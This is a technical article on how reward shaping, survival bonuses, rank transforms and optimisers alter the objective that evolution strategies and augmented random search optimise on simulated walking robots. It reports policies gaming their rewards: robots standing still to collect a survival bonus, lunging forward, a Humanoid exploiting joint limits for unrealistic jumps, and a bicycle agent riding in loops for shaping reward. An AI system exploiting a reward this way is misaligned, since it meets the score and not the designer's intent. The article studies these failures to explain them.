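# How reward shaping and rank transforms change the objective in evolution strategies and random search

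## How does policy search without gradients work, and what objective does it state?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial, with a numerical reward as its guide. The program's rule for acting is its policy: a function from what the agent observes to what it does, with a vector of parameters $\theta$ that determines the mapping. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position until a time limit or a failure ends it. At every time step the environment pays a reward, and the sum over the episode is the return. Starting positions and the environment's responses vary at random, so the same policy can earn 3,000 in one episode and 400 in the next. The usual goal is the policy with the highest return on average,

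$$\max_{\theta} F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[R(\theta,\xi)],$$

where $R(\theta,\xi)$ is the return of a single episode and $\xi$ stands for everything random in it.

Evolution strategies (ES) and random search pursue this goal without derivatives. They perturb the parameters at random, run each perturbed policy for a whole episode, and shift the parameters toward the perturbations that scored well. Training that uses only the returns of perturbed policies is called zeroth-order policy search. It suits problems where the return has no usable gradient, for example because a small change in the parameters makes a robot fall over and the return drops abruptly.

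According to Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, the method is at least fifty years old and several research communities have rediscovered it under different names. Interest revived when Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes by spreading the episodes over 1,440 parallel workers. Mania and colleagues responded with a simpler method, augmented random search (ARS), which got competitive results with linear policies, where each action is a weighted sum of the observations.

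Practitioners rarely use raw returns in these methods. They drop a term from the reward, add a constant to it, or replace the returns with their ranks. Such a change may only make the search faster or steadier, or it may lead the search to a different policy. Telling these cases apart requires knowing precisely what objective the unaltered method maximizes.

### One iteration

Basic random search, the core of ARS, fits in a few lines. The algorithm draws $N$ random vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$, each as long as $\theta$, with entries from a standard normal distribution. For each vector it builds two policies, $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_k$ and $\theta-\sigma\epsilon_k$, where the fixed number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation. These two policies are an antithetic pair. Each runs for one episode. The algorithm subtracts the second return from the first, multiplies $\epsilon_k$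 by the difference, averages over the $N$ pairs and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_k)-R(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_k)\big]\,\epsilon_k .$$

Suppose a policy has two parameters and is tested with two pairs of opposite perturbations. Along $\epsilon_1=(1,\,-0.5)$, the returns are 320 and 280, a difference of 40. Along $\epsilon_2=(-0.2,\,0.8)$, they are 290 and 310, a difference of −20. The average of the two directions, weighted by these differences, is $(22,\,-18)$, so the update raises the first parameter and lowers the second, by amounts proportional to $\alpha$.

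The ES update of Salimans and colleagues is nearly the same thing. In its basic form it has no subtraction: it draws $n$ perturbations, collects one return $R_i$ for each, and sets

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

Salimans and colleagues also evaluate perturbations in antithetic pairs to reduce variance. If the two policies in a pair earn 5,100 and 5,000, the pair multiplies $\epsilon$ by their difference, 100, whereas a single evaluation multiplies it by about 5,000. Most of that 5,000 carries no information about direction. It would average out over many draws, but with few draws it outweighs the signal.

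By the same reasoning, subtracting a fixed number from every return does not change the average update, because $\epsilon$ averages to zero. *Derivative-free global minimization for a class of multiple minima problems* (2020) subtracts such a number in its gradient estimate for this kind of smoothing. Adding a constant to every time step's reward, however, can change the average update, because episodes can differ in length.

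Both updates use only one number from each episode, its return. A return of 3,000 enters the update the same way whether it came from quick strides or from a long time spent upright. Changing the reward therefore affects the search only by changing each episode's total.

### The smoothed objective

A single update is a noisy thing, and it is the average update that has a clean description. Define the smoothed objective as the expected return of a randomly perturbed policy,

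$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\,[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)].$$

Its gradient follows from a device that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use for search distributions in general. Write the expectation as an integral of $F(z)$ against the probability density of the perturbed parameters $z$. Only the density depends on $\theta$, so only the density needs differentiating, and $F$ itself can be as jagged as it likes. For a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of the log-density is $(z-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. Hence

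$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon].$$

The right-hand side is what the ES update estimates, so on average ES moves by $\alpha\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)$. For antithetic pairs, $-\epsilon$ is as likely as $\epsilon$, the two halves of the difference contribute equally, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-R(\theta-\sigma\epsilon))\,\epsilon\big]=2\sigma\,\nabla F_\sigma(\theta).$$

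Basic random search thus follows the same gradient with a different constant in front, which the step size absorbs. (Mania and colleagues print the increment without the vector $\epsilon$ and without the factor of one half. Their algorithm has the vector in the right place.)

A one-parameter example shows what the smoothing does. Suppose a robot stays up and earns 1 when $\theta>0$, and falls and earns 0 otherwise. The return is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative gives no direction. The smoothed objective is the probability that a perturbed parameter is positive, which is an S-shaped curve with a slope everywhere. At $\theta=-\sigma$, about 16% of perturbed policies stay up, and the update moves $\theta$ toward them. At $\theta=+\sigma$, the unperturbed policy already earns the full 1, but the smoothed objective is only 0.84 because about 16% of perturbed policies still fall.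 The update therefore keeps moving $\theta$ away from the jump, which raises the average return of the perturbed policies without changing the return of the unperturbed one.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) centers on this distinction. One of its tests uses an artificial two-parameter landscape shaped like a donut, with the highest reward around a central hole where reward drops to zero. With $\sigma=0.16$, ES settled in the middle of the hole, where the central policy scores worst, because the perturbed copies land on the ring from there. With $\sigma=0.04$, it moved far enough to keep the tail of the cloud of copies out of the hole. With $\sigma=0.002$, it sat close to the hole's edge and behaved much like ordinary gradient ascent. The same tendency appeared in a neural network of about 167,000 weights that controlled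 a walking humanoid. Policies from ES tolerated random changes to their parameters much better than policies of similar performance from a genetic algorithm or a policy gradient method.

As $\sigma$ shrinks, $F_\sigma(\theta)$ approaches $F(\theta)$ wherever $F$ is continuous. If the gradient of $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ (it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved), the two differ by at most $L\sigma^2 d/2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If the return jumps when the robot falls, this bound does not hold near the jump. In the example above, the smoothed objective at $\theta=0$ stays at one half no matter how small $\sigma$ gets.

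Why not simply make $\sigma$ tiny, then? Because returns are noisy, and a difference between two noisy returns, divided by a tiny $\sigma$, is mostly noise. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give the trade-off a precise form. When one perturbs each of $n$ parameters in turn in both directions, with an error of at most $\epsilon_f$ in every function value, the error of the gradient estimate is at most

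$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,M\sigma^2}{6}+\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon_f}{\sigma},$$

where $M$ limits how fast the curvature changes. Large $\sigma$ inflates the first term and small $\sigma$ the second. Random Gaussian directions face the same trade-off, and the number of directions that guarantees an accurate gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Their analysis assumes a smooth function and bounded noise, neither of which one can count on with a robot that falls over, so the formula is a guide to the mechanism and no more. Salimans and colleagues add that the raw parameter count can mislead, since copying every input of a linear model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. Either way, a practical update can point well away from $\nabla F_\sigma$. The claim that ES climbs the smoothed objective is a claim about its average.

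As Salimans and colleagues point out, policy gradient methods also smooth the objective, but they add noise to the actions instead of the parameters.

### The locomotion tasks and their reward

Much of the evidence about altered rewards comes from a small set of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs in a plane, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a figure with arms and legs. Each is supposed to move forward, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, part of the documentation of the benchmark's current version, gives a reward per step of the form

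$$r_t = \underbrace{5}_{\text{survival bonus}} + \underbrace{1.25\,v_x}_{\text{forward progress}} - \underbrace{0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2}_{\text{action cost}} - \text{contact cost},$$

where $v_x$ is forward velocity and $a$ the vector of torques at the joints. The contact cost is a small penalty for strong external forces on the body. The foundation's pages for *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant* describe the same structure with other weights.

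| Task | Survival bonus per step | Weight on forward velocity | Weight on squared action | Contact cost | What counts as a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | no | height 0.7 or less, or torso angle beyond ±0.2 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | no | height outside 0.8–2.0, or torso angle beyond ±1 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | yes | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 |

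The survival bonus is constant per step, but its total depends on how long the robot stays up, because a fall ends the episode. Over $T$ steps, a Humanoid policy collects $5T$ from the bonus alone, up to 5,000. The Humanoid would have to move at 4 metres per second to earn as much from forward progress as from the bonus, compared with 1 metre per second for the other three robots. Mania and colleagues counted Humanoid as solved at an average return of 6,000, which a robot that never falls can reach at about 0.8 metres per second, before penalties are subtracted.

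These are the defaults of version 5, but the early experiments used version 1. Humanoid's bonus was also 5 in version 1, though other details have changed since. Before version 5, the environments gave the bonus even on steps where the robot had already fallen, and in version 4 a bug kept Humanoid's contact cost at zero. Exactly what a return reported on "Humanoid" measures therefore depends on the version.

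### Where the objective can change

Here, the stated reward is the one a benchmark uses to describe its task and authors use to report results, and the training reward is the one the search receives. The two can differ. Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training, because with it ARS found policies that stand still, and then evaluated the finished policies on the default reward, which includes the bonus. The two rewards can also differ in routine engineering. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, in its guide to loading one's own robot models, recommends starting with the action cost at zero and raising it as needed. Salimans and colleagues capped episode length to keep processors busy and adjusted the cap during training, for instance setting it to twice the current average length. A policy that would have kept earning reward past the cap loses that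 part of its return.

Smoothing changes the objective even when the reward is unchanged, because the search climbs the smoothed objective $F_\sigma$ instead of $F$. $F_\sigma$ depends on both the size and the shape of the perturbations. One version of ARS normalizes each observation using its running mean and standard deviation, and Mania and colleagues show that this amounts to perturbing some weights of the linear policy more than others.

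Before each update, Salimans and colleagues replace the episode returns with their ranks, to limit the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to get stuck early in local optima (policies that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere). ARS keeps the returns and divides the update step by their standard deviation.

Finally, the optimiser turns the estimated gradient into a step. Salimans and colleagues use Adam, which keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. They also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters toward zero. With plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty for large parameters from the objective.

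Mania, Guy and Recht wrote that ranks and Adam change the direction of the updates in ES and so make it "difficult to ascertain the objective Evolution Strategies is actually optimizing." They made this criticism in one sentence of a passage about step sizes, without a derivation, and kept it unchanged in the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*. A milder version of the criticism applies to their own method, since they trained on one reward and reported another. But they said which term they removed, so a reader can write down the training reward.

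The remark also groups Adam with rank transforms, but only Adam leaves the objective unchanged. With exact gradients, Adam stops only where the gradient is zero, as plain gradient ascent does, though with noisy gradients this is not guaranteed. Adam takes a different path, so it can reach a different peak if the objective has several. Ranks violate an assumption in the derivation of $\nabla F_\sigma$, which requires each score to depend only on the perturbed parameters and the randomness of one episode. A rank also depends on every other policy in the population, which changes whenever $\theta$ does.

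## Why did a reward for staying upright produce policies that stand still?

When Mania and colleagues left the survival bonus in the training reward, ARS found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. Standing still that long on the Humanoid task earns a reward of 5,000, minus a small penalty for the torques that keep the robot upright.

ARS later found Humanoid policies that averaged a reward of 11,600, so the Humanoid can do better than stand still. Mania and colleagues therefore describe standing as a likely local optimum. A search that starts from scratch must try policies that step forward and soon fall before it finds one that walks, and policies that fall early miss much of the bonus for staying upright. Mania and colleagues therefore removed the bonus from training on all four tasks that include it.

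### Standing against falling

We can compare three policies for the Humanoid, leaving the penalties aside. The first stands still. The second gains 1 point per step by moving forward but falls at step 200. The third moves at the same speed as the second and never falls.

| Policy | Return with a bonus of 5 | Return without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Moves forward, falls at step 200 | 1,200 | 200 |
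| Moves forward for 1,000 steps | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Walking for the whole episode has the highest return in both columns, but the bonus reverses the order of the standing and falling policies. Early in training, the search has not yet found a full-length walk, so the direction of the update depends on how these two compare. If they form an antithetic pair, standing returns 3,800 more than falling with the bonus, but 200 less without it, because the falling policy moves before it falls. Removing the bonus therefore reverses the direction in which the pair changes the parameters.

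A much smaller bonus would do the same. If the bonus is $b$ per step, standing earns $1000b$ and the falling policy earns $200(b+1)$, so standing wins whenever $b$ is above 0.25. In general, a policy that gains $g$ per step and falls at step $T$ loses to standing when

$$b > \frac{gT}{1000-T}.$$

The Humanoid earns a bonus of 5 for each step it stays upright, so a policy that stands still for a 1,000-step episode scores 5,000. A policy that earns 1 more point per step has to stay up for more than 833 steps to beat that score.

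The search may favour standing even over a policy that walks the full distance, because it climbs the smoothed objective, the average return of perturbed copies. In a hypothetical case, half the copies of the walking policy complete the episode and half fall at step 300, while all copies of the standing policy stay up. With the bonus, the average return is 3,900 for walking and 5,000 for standing, so the smoothed objective favours standing. Without the bonus, the averages are 650 and 0, so it favours walking. Mania and colleagues observed this kind of fragility in Humanoid, where small changes to the weights of a high-scoring policy can make it fall early.

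### ARS without the bonus

Because the evaluation reward still included the bonus, Mania and colleagues also had to choose what return counted as success. Earlier papers had used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 on the Humanoid. A robot can reach the first by standing still for half the episode, and it can score above 5,000 by standing until the end and then toppling forward. Mania and colleagues considered such thresholds meaningless for locomotion and chose 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had. The bonus adds at most 5,000, so a policy that reaches 6,000 must earn at least 1,000 from movement after penalties. The best Humanoid policy scored 11,600, which means it earned at least 6,600 under the reward ARS used in training, without the bonus.

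Mania and colleagues first ran ARS with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws in a run). The best version for each task reached the task's threshold after an average of 1,973 episodes on Hopper, 20,800 on Ant, 24,000 on Walker2d and 142,600 on Humanoid. A policy gradient method from an earlier paper had needed 8,640 episodes on Hopper and about 130,000 on Humanoid. They took the figures for other methods from the literature and did not rerun those methods without the bonus, so differences in training reward as well as algorithm may affect the comparison.

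The results on three seeds also made the method look better than it was, because the same seeds had been used to choose its settings. With 100 fresh seeds, ARS succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. On the Humanoid, it took a median of 21 minutes to reach a return of 6,000 on a machine with 48 processors, but a quarter of the seeds took more than 45 minutes. Some of the weaker runs would have reached high returns with more iterations, while others settled into local optima. Among the seeds that trained slowly, Mania and colleagues found Humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

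Recht (2018), one of the three authors, also criticized the successful runs. On his blog he showed four gaits that scored above 6,000 and remarked that none looked particularly realistic. He called the 11,600 gait "very goofy" and doubted that it would work on a real robot. He partly blamed MuJoCo, which smooths the contact between foot and ground to speed up simulation. The reward also contributes, since it favors velocity in one direction and has no term for which way the robot faces or how many legs it uses. Subtracting the bonus removed the reward for standing, but the remaining reward still favored speed, and many odd gaits are fast.

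The evidence that the bonus caused policies to stand still is weaker than the evidence for how well ARS performed without it. The ARS paper's main text describes the standing policies but doesn't report scores for runs that kept the bonus or how many seeds produced standing. Later work made better controlled comparisons on other simulated robots.

### Why pay for standing at all?

Mania and colleagues guessed that the bonus was meant to help stochastic policies, which choose each action partly at random. Such policies are common in policy gradient methods because the randomness allows unbiased gradient estimates. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) discusses that property and reports results on 3D walking tasks. Random actions make it hard for a robot to hold a pose, and it may have to learn balance before anything else. ARS policies are deterministic,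 so the same observation always produces the same action. They can easily hold a still pose, and a bonus for doing so can leave training stuck on standing still.

This is plausible, but they don't document what the benchmark's designers intended, and a survival bonus can serve another purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. If penalties outweigh everything else at the start of training, a policy can improve its return most quickly by falling over at once. A large enough survival reward removes that incentive whether or not the actions are random.

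If the guess is right, deterministic policies should also do well without the bonus. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found a counterexample in *Learning to Locomote*. They trained Walker2D in PyBullet, a free physics simulator with its own versions of the MuJoCo robots, using survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They tested every policy without the bonus to make the results comparable, and averaged over ten runs. The default bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. The robot learned to fall forward when it had no bonus, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step.

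Their algorithm was TD3, which learns a deterministic policy and a prediction of the future reward of each action. TD3 adds a little random noise to the actions while it explores, so this is not a pure case of deterministic control. The result still shows that removing the bonus does not solve the problem in general. Falling forward is also a local optimum, because a lunge earns a burst of velocity reward and, without a bonus, the robot loses little when the episode ends.

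Reda and colleagues met the standing problem again when they had the policy set target angles for the joints instead of torques, with a simple controller holding the joints at those angles. The policy could now stand by giving the same targets at every step, and training became more likely to get stuck there, most of all on Walker2D. This time they kept the bonus and varied the robot's starting poses more widely at first. How strongly a bonus draws a search toward standing therefore depends on how easy standing is, as well as on the size of the bonus.

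TD3 also differs from ES and ARS in how it counts the bonus. Reda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. Standing forever with a bonus of $b$ is then worth $100b$ from the start of the episode, compared with $1000b$ for an undiscounted return over 1,000 steps. In the earlier example, the policy that falls at step 200 is worth about $86.6(b+1)$. Standing beats it only if $b$ is above roughly 6.5, compared with 0.25 when every step counts in full. This may partly explain why a bonus of 1 can help TD3 and trap ES on the same robot, although none of these experiments varied the discount factor and the bonus together.

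### Rewards that suit one algorithm and not another

Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, found that ES produced policies that stand still on most of the PyBullet robots. They compared the ES of Salimans and colleagues with PPO, a policy gradient method whose policies are stochastic. PyBullet's default reward adds up speed toward a target, a bonus for staying upright, and penalties for energy use, large actions, joints at their limits and falling. They ran each algorithm ten times on each robot.

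ES earned higher returns than PPO on four of the five robots, but PPO's robots travelled much farther, so return was a misleading measure of how well the robots had learned to walk. Most of the ES robots had found a posture that kept them upright without moving, and the Humanoid shuffled on the spot to delay its fall. Standing still earns the bonus for staying upright and also avoids most of the penalties for effort.

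Pagliuca and colleagues then redesigned the reward for ES, one robot at a time. They started by rewarding only speed and added terms where that led to unwanted behavior.

| PyBullet robot | Default bonus per step | Reward redesigned for ES | ES return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | speed toward the target only | 2,293 ± 316 |
| Walker2D | 1 | speed toward the target only | 1,232 ± 377 |
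| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 1 | speed, minus 0.1 for each joint at its limit | 2,571 ± 460 |
| Ant | 1 | as for HalfCheetah, plus a bonus of 0.01 and a small penalty on large actions | 1,422 ± 493 |
| Humanoid | 2 | as for Ant, but with a bonus of 0.75, a penalty for pushing joints past their limits and a penalty for facing away from the target | 1,867 ± 308 |

The returns come from a later set of runs in the same paper, apparently with the redesigned rewards. They can't be compared directly with returns under the default reward because the scales differ. But on Hopper and Walker2D, a robot that stands still earns nothing under the new reward, so a return in the thousands has to come from movement. Measured by distance travelled, ES now did well on all five robots in most if not all runs.

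The Humanoid is an exception to the idea that ES should do without a bonus. With almost no bonus, it learned to push its joints past their limits and then reverse the motors, which launched it toward the target in a physically unrealistic jump before it fell. Pagliuca and colleagues penalised this behaviour and, to make falls less likely, raised the bonus to 0.75, which is substantial but less than half the default.

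Pagliuca and colleagues also trained PPO with the redesigned rewards, and it performed badly on every robot except the Humanoid. It never began to improve on Hopper and Walker2D, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it improved for a while and then got worse. They concluded that comparing the two kinds of algorithm can be biased if both have to use a reward designed for one of them. The same concern applies to the ARS results, where one side of the comparison had a reward adjusted to suit it.

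*Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) tested four algorithms, each with and without the upright bonus, and measured distance travelled. On the PyBullet Hopper and Walker2D, ES walked without the bonus and stood still with it. PPO walked with the bonus, but without it the robots fell after a few steps. Milano and Nolfi attribute the difference to PPO's random actions, which prevent it from settling into a motionless pose but also make it dependent on a reward for balance. This matches the guess in the ARS paper.

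The other two algorithms fit the explanation less well. TD3 has a deterministic policy, yet it failed without the bonus on Walker2D and in some of the Hopper runs, consistent with Reda and colleagues' findings. Soft actor-critic has a stochastic policy and is rewarded for randomness, yet it learned to walk without the bonus in most runs and did about as well on average with it. If random actions alone explained the differences, these two results should have been reversed. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the algorithms also differ in how well they explore. On a harder task, a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it.

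Milano and Nolfi also trained ES with noisy actions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 helped on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. When the standard deviation started near 1, as in PPO, ES did worse on all three. The result with strong noise supports the claim that such noise makes walking harder to learn. Showing that noise makes the bonus useful would require training ES with strong noise both with and without the bonus, and neither paper reports that experiment.

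The survival bonus does not always lead ES to policies that stand still. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran ES on the MuJoCo robots with the bonus in the reward, and it averaged 3,284 on Hopper and 5,087 on Walker2d. Standing still earns at most 1,000 on either, so these robots were clearly moving. The Humanoid averaged 5,661, which is too close to the reward for standing still to show much about whether it walked. In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Channon used a replica of the same ES on Humanoid-v1 and found that the median distance walked doubled with either a lower action cost after a start-up period or a penalty for poor balance. The robots must therefore have been walking some distance before the change. ES differs from ARS in its neural network policies, its use of ranks and its optimiser, among other things, and these results do not show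 which of these differences kept it from standing still.

These bonus experiments all date from 2018 to 2022, and newer tests with ES or random search are hard to find. The bonus is still in use, and *WestWorld* (2026) reports results on Hopper with the standard reward, which includes it. In the DeepMind Control Suite version of Hopper, according to *Can we hop in general?* (2024), the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and a robot that falls earns 0 while the episode continues. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) automates the search for reward functions and trains walking robots on them with PPO. It judges each candidate reward function by a separate score, based on the robot's tracking error plus a penalty for falls. A robot that had learned to stand still for a bonus would do badly on that score whenever it was told to move.

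## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Removing the survival bonus from the Humanoid task meant subtracting the same number from the reward at every step. Such a reward offset treats all states and actions alike, but it changes the objective whenever policies differ in how long their episodes last. If a designer adds a constant $c$ to every step's reward, the return of an episode of $T$ steps rises by $cT$. Averaging over episodes gives

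$$F_c(\theta)=F(\theta)+c\,L(\theta),$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the policy's expected episode length.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c$ times the episode length to the return. If every episode runs for the same number of steps, as in the DeepMind Control Suite's Hopper, all policies gain the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If lengths vary, a positive $c$ favors longer episodes and a negative $c$ favors shorter ones. In plain ES and basic random search, the average update then follows $\nabla F_\sigma+c\,\nabla L_\sigma$, where $F_\sigma$ is the average original return of the perturbed policies and $L_\sigma$ is their average episode length.

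Suppose policy A has the higher return and policy B has the longer episodes. B overtakes A once

$$c>\frac{F(A)-F(B)}{L(B)-L(A)}.$$

For the falling and standing Humanoids, this gives the threshold of 0.25 found earlier.

In some tasks, the constant offset is the whole reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses two such tasks. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays balanced on a cart. Mountain Car gives −1 for every step until a car gets out of a valley, with a limit of 200 steps. A car that escapes at step 120 scores −120, and one that never escapes scores −200. Adding 1 to the reward at every step makes both scores 0. Adding 2 instead makes them 120 and 200, so the car that never escapes scores higher.

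Adding a constant once to every return is much safer. The constant cancels within antithetic pairs, and it doesn't change the policies' ranks or the standard deviation that ARS divides its step by.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add a reward that is more informative than a constant. An agent that must reach a distant goal may receive no reward until it arrives, so a designer might also reward progress along the way. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave such a reward to an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal, and it rode in a loop that collected the extra reward repeatedly. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) attributes such failures partly to rewarding the agent for entering a region without penalizing it for leaving.

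Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of added reward in 1999 that does charge for leaving. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$f(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor, with $\gamma=1$ for no discounting. Take an episode that visits the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$. As Grześ shows, its extra rewards add up to

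$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The policy cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because no action comes before it. In a discounted task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

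Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. As Müller and Kudenko explain, no other kind of shaping term is sure to preserve the best policy when the designer assumes nothing about the task's rewards and transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve optimal policies, including those that do more than add a term.

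Potential-based shaping can change the best policy when an episode can end in more than one state. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the original proof covers only tasks that never end or that have a single absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. Grześ gives a counterexample with two goals, where entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, and the agent chooses between them from a state of potential 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. The first goal, which is worse, then has the higher shaped reward for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

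Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$ in the sum of shaping rewards. He had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum. Without discounting, the potential at the final states can be any value, as long as it is the same for all of them.

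### What the survival bonus leaves out

A survival bonus is nearly a case of potential-based shaping. Give every state the same potential, $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$, and each step earns

$$\gamma\Phi-\Phi=-(1-\gamma)\Phi=c.$$

Müller and Kudenko point out this equivalence. They add that a constant shift can still change the best policy, because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode and a constant shift does not meet that condition.

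The size of the omission follows from the telescoped sum. A robot that falls after $T$ steps has collected bonuses worth $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Proper shaping would also pay it $c/(1-\gamma)$ at time $T$, for a total of

$$\frac{c(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

whatever $T$ is. The closing payment equals the discounted value of all the bonuses the robot would have received had it stayed up forever. With a bonus of 5 and $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that falls at step 200 has collected about 433 and would be due another 67, both valued from the start of the episode. The survival bonus withholds the 67, which is why it favours staying up.

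ES and ARS normally use undiscounted returns, for which $c/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite. A potential that changes with time avoids this infinite term. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the guarantee to such potentials in 2012. With a limit of $H$ steps, the potential $-c(H-t)$ adds $c$ per step, and the term added at the end of the episode becomes $c(H-T)$, the total bonus for the steps that the robot missed. The Humanoid that fell at step 200 with a return of 1,200 would gain another 4,000 and finish with 5,200, ahead of the 5,000 for standing still. Every return is then exactly 5,000 above its value without the bonus, so a designer might as well leave the bonus out.

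### No effect on whole-episode search

The telescoped sum has a stark consequence for methods that use only the return. Suppose that all episodes start in the same state, that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, and that the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor. Then

$$R'(\theta,\xi)=R(\theta,\xi)-\Phi(s_0)$$

for every policy in every single episode. The last term is a constant added once to each return. It cancels in antithetic pairs and leaves ranks and standard deviations as they were. If two runs of ARS use the same random numbers, one with the shaping reward and one without, they pass through the same parameters at every iteration. Even a perfect potential makes no difference.

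No paper on ES or random search seems to make this argument, though it needs only Grześ's formula and the form of the update. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest published argument, for a task that gives reward only at the goal. With the final potential at zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so an agent cannot estimate its distance from the goal by comparing returns. Likewise, if no policy in a population reaches the goal, all the differences between their returns are zero, with or without shaping.

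Salimans and colleagues list indifference to delayed rewards among the advantages of ES. Potential-based shaping changes when reward arrives but not the differences between total rewards, so it cannot help a method that is unaffected by timing.

Any shaping reward that helps ES or ARS under these conditions has therefore changed how some policies compare with others. The best policy may still be the same, as in the Humanoid example, but potential-based shaping no longer guarantees this, so someone has to check it for each task.

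Cipollone and colleagues gave up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. They keep nonzero potentials at the end of episodes, which gives the agent a lasting incentive to reach promising states, and train a second learner on the original reward from the same experience. That requires an algorithm that can learn about one policy from data gathered by another, which standard ES and ARS do not do. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an alternative by Behboudian and colleagues, who shrink the shaping reward to zero during training. This would also work with ES, in that the final updates would follow the original reward, but by then the search might be near a local optimum that it would not otherwise have approached.

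Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) combine ES with potential-based shaping in *EvIL* and report faster training. Their ES adjusts the potential function, while a separate reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the shaped reward. ES is scored on how efficiently this training goes, so the shaping acts on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What step-by-step learners can gain

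Q-learning, the standard example of a step-by-step learner, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, it moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The timing of rewards therefore matters a great deal early in training.

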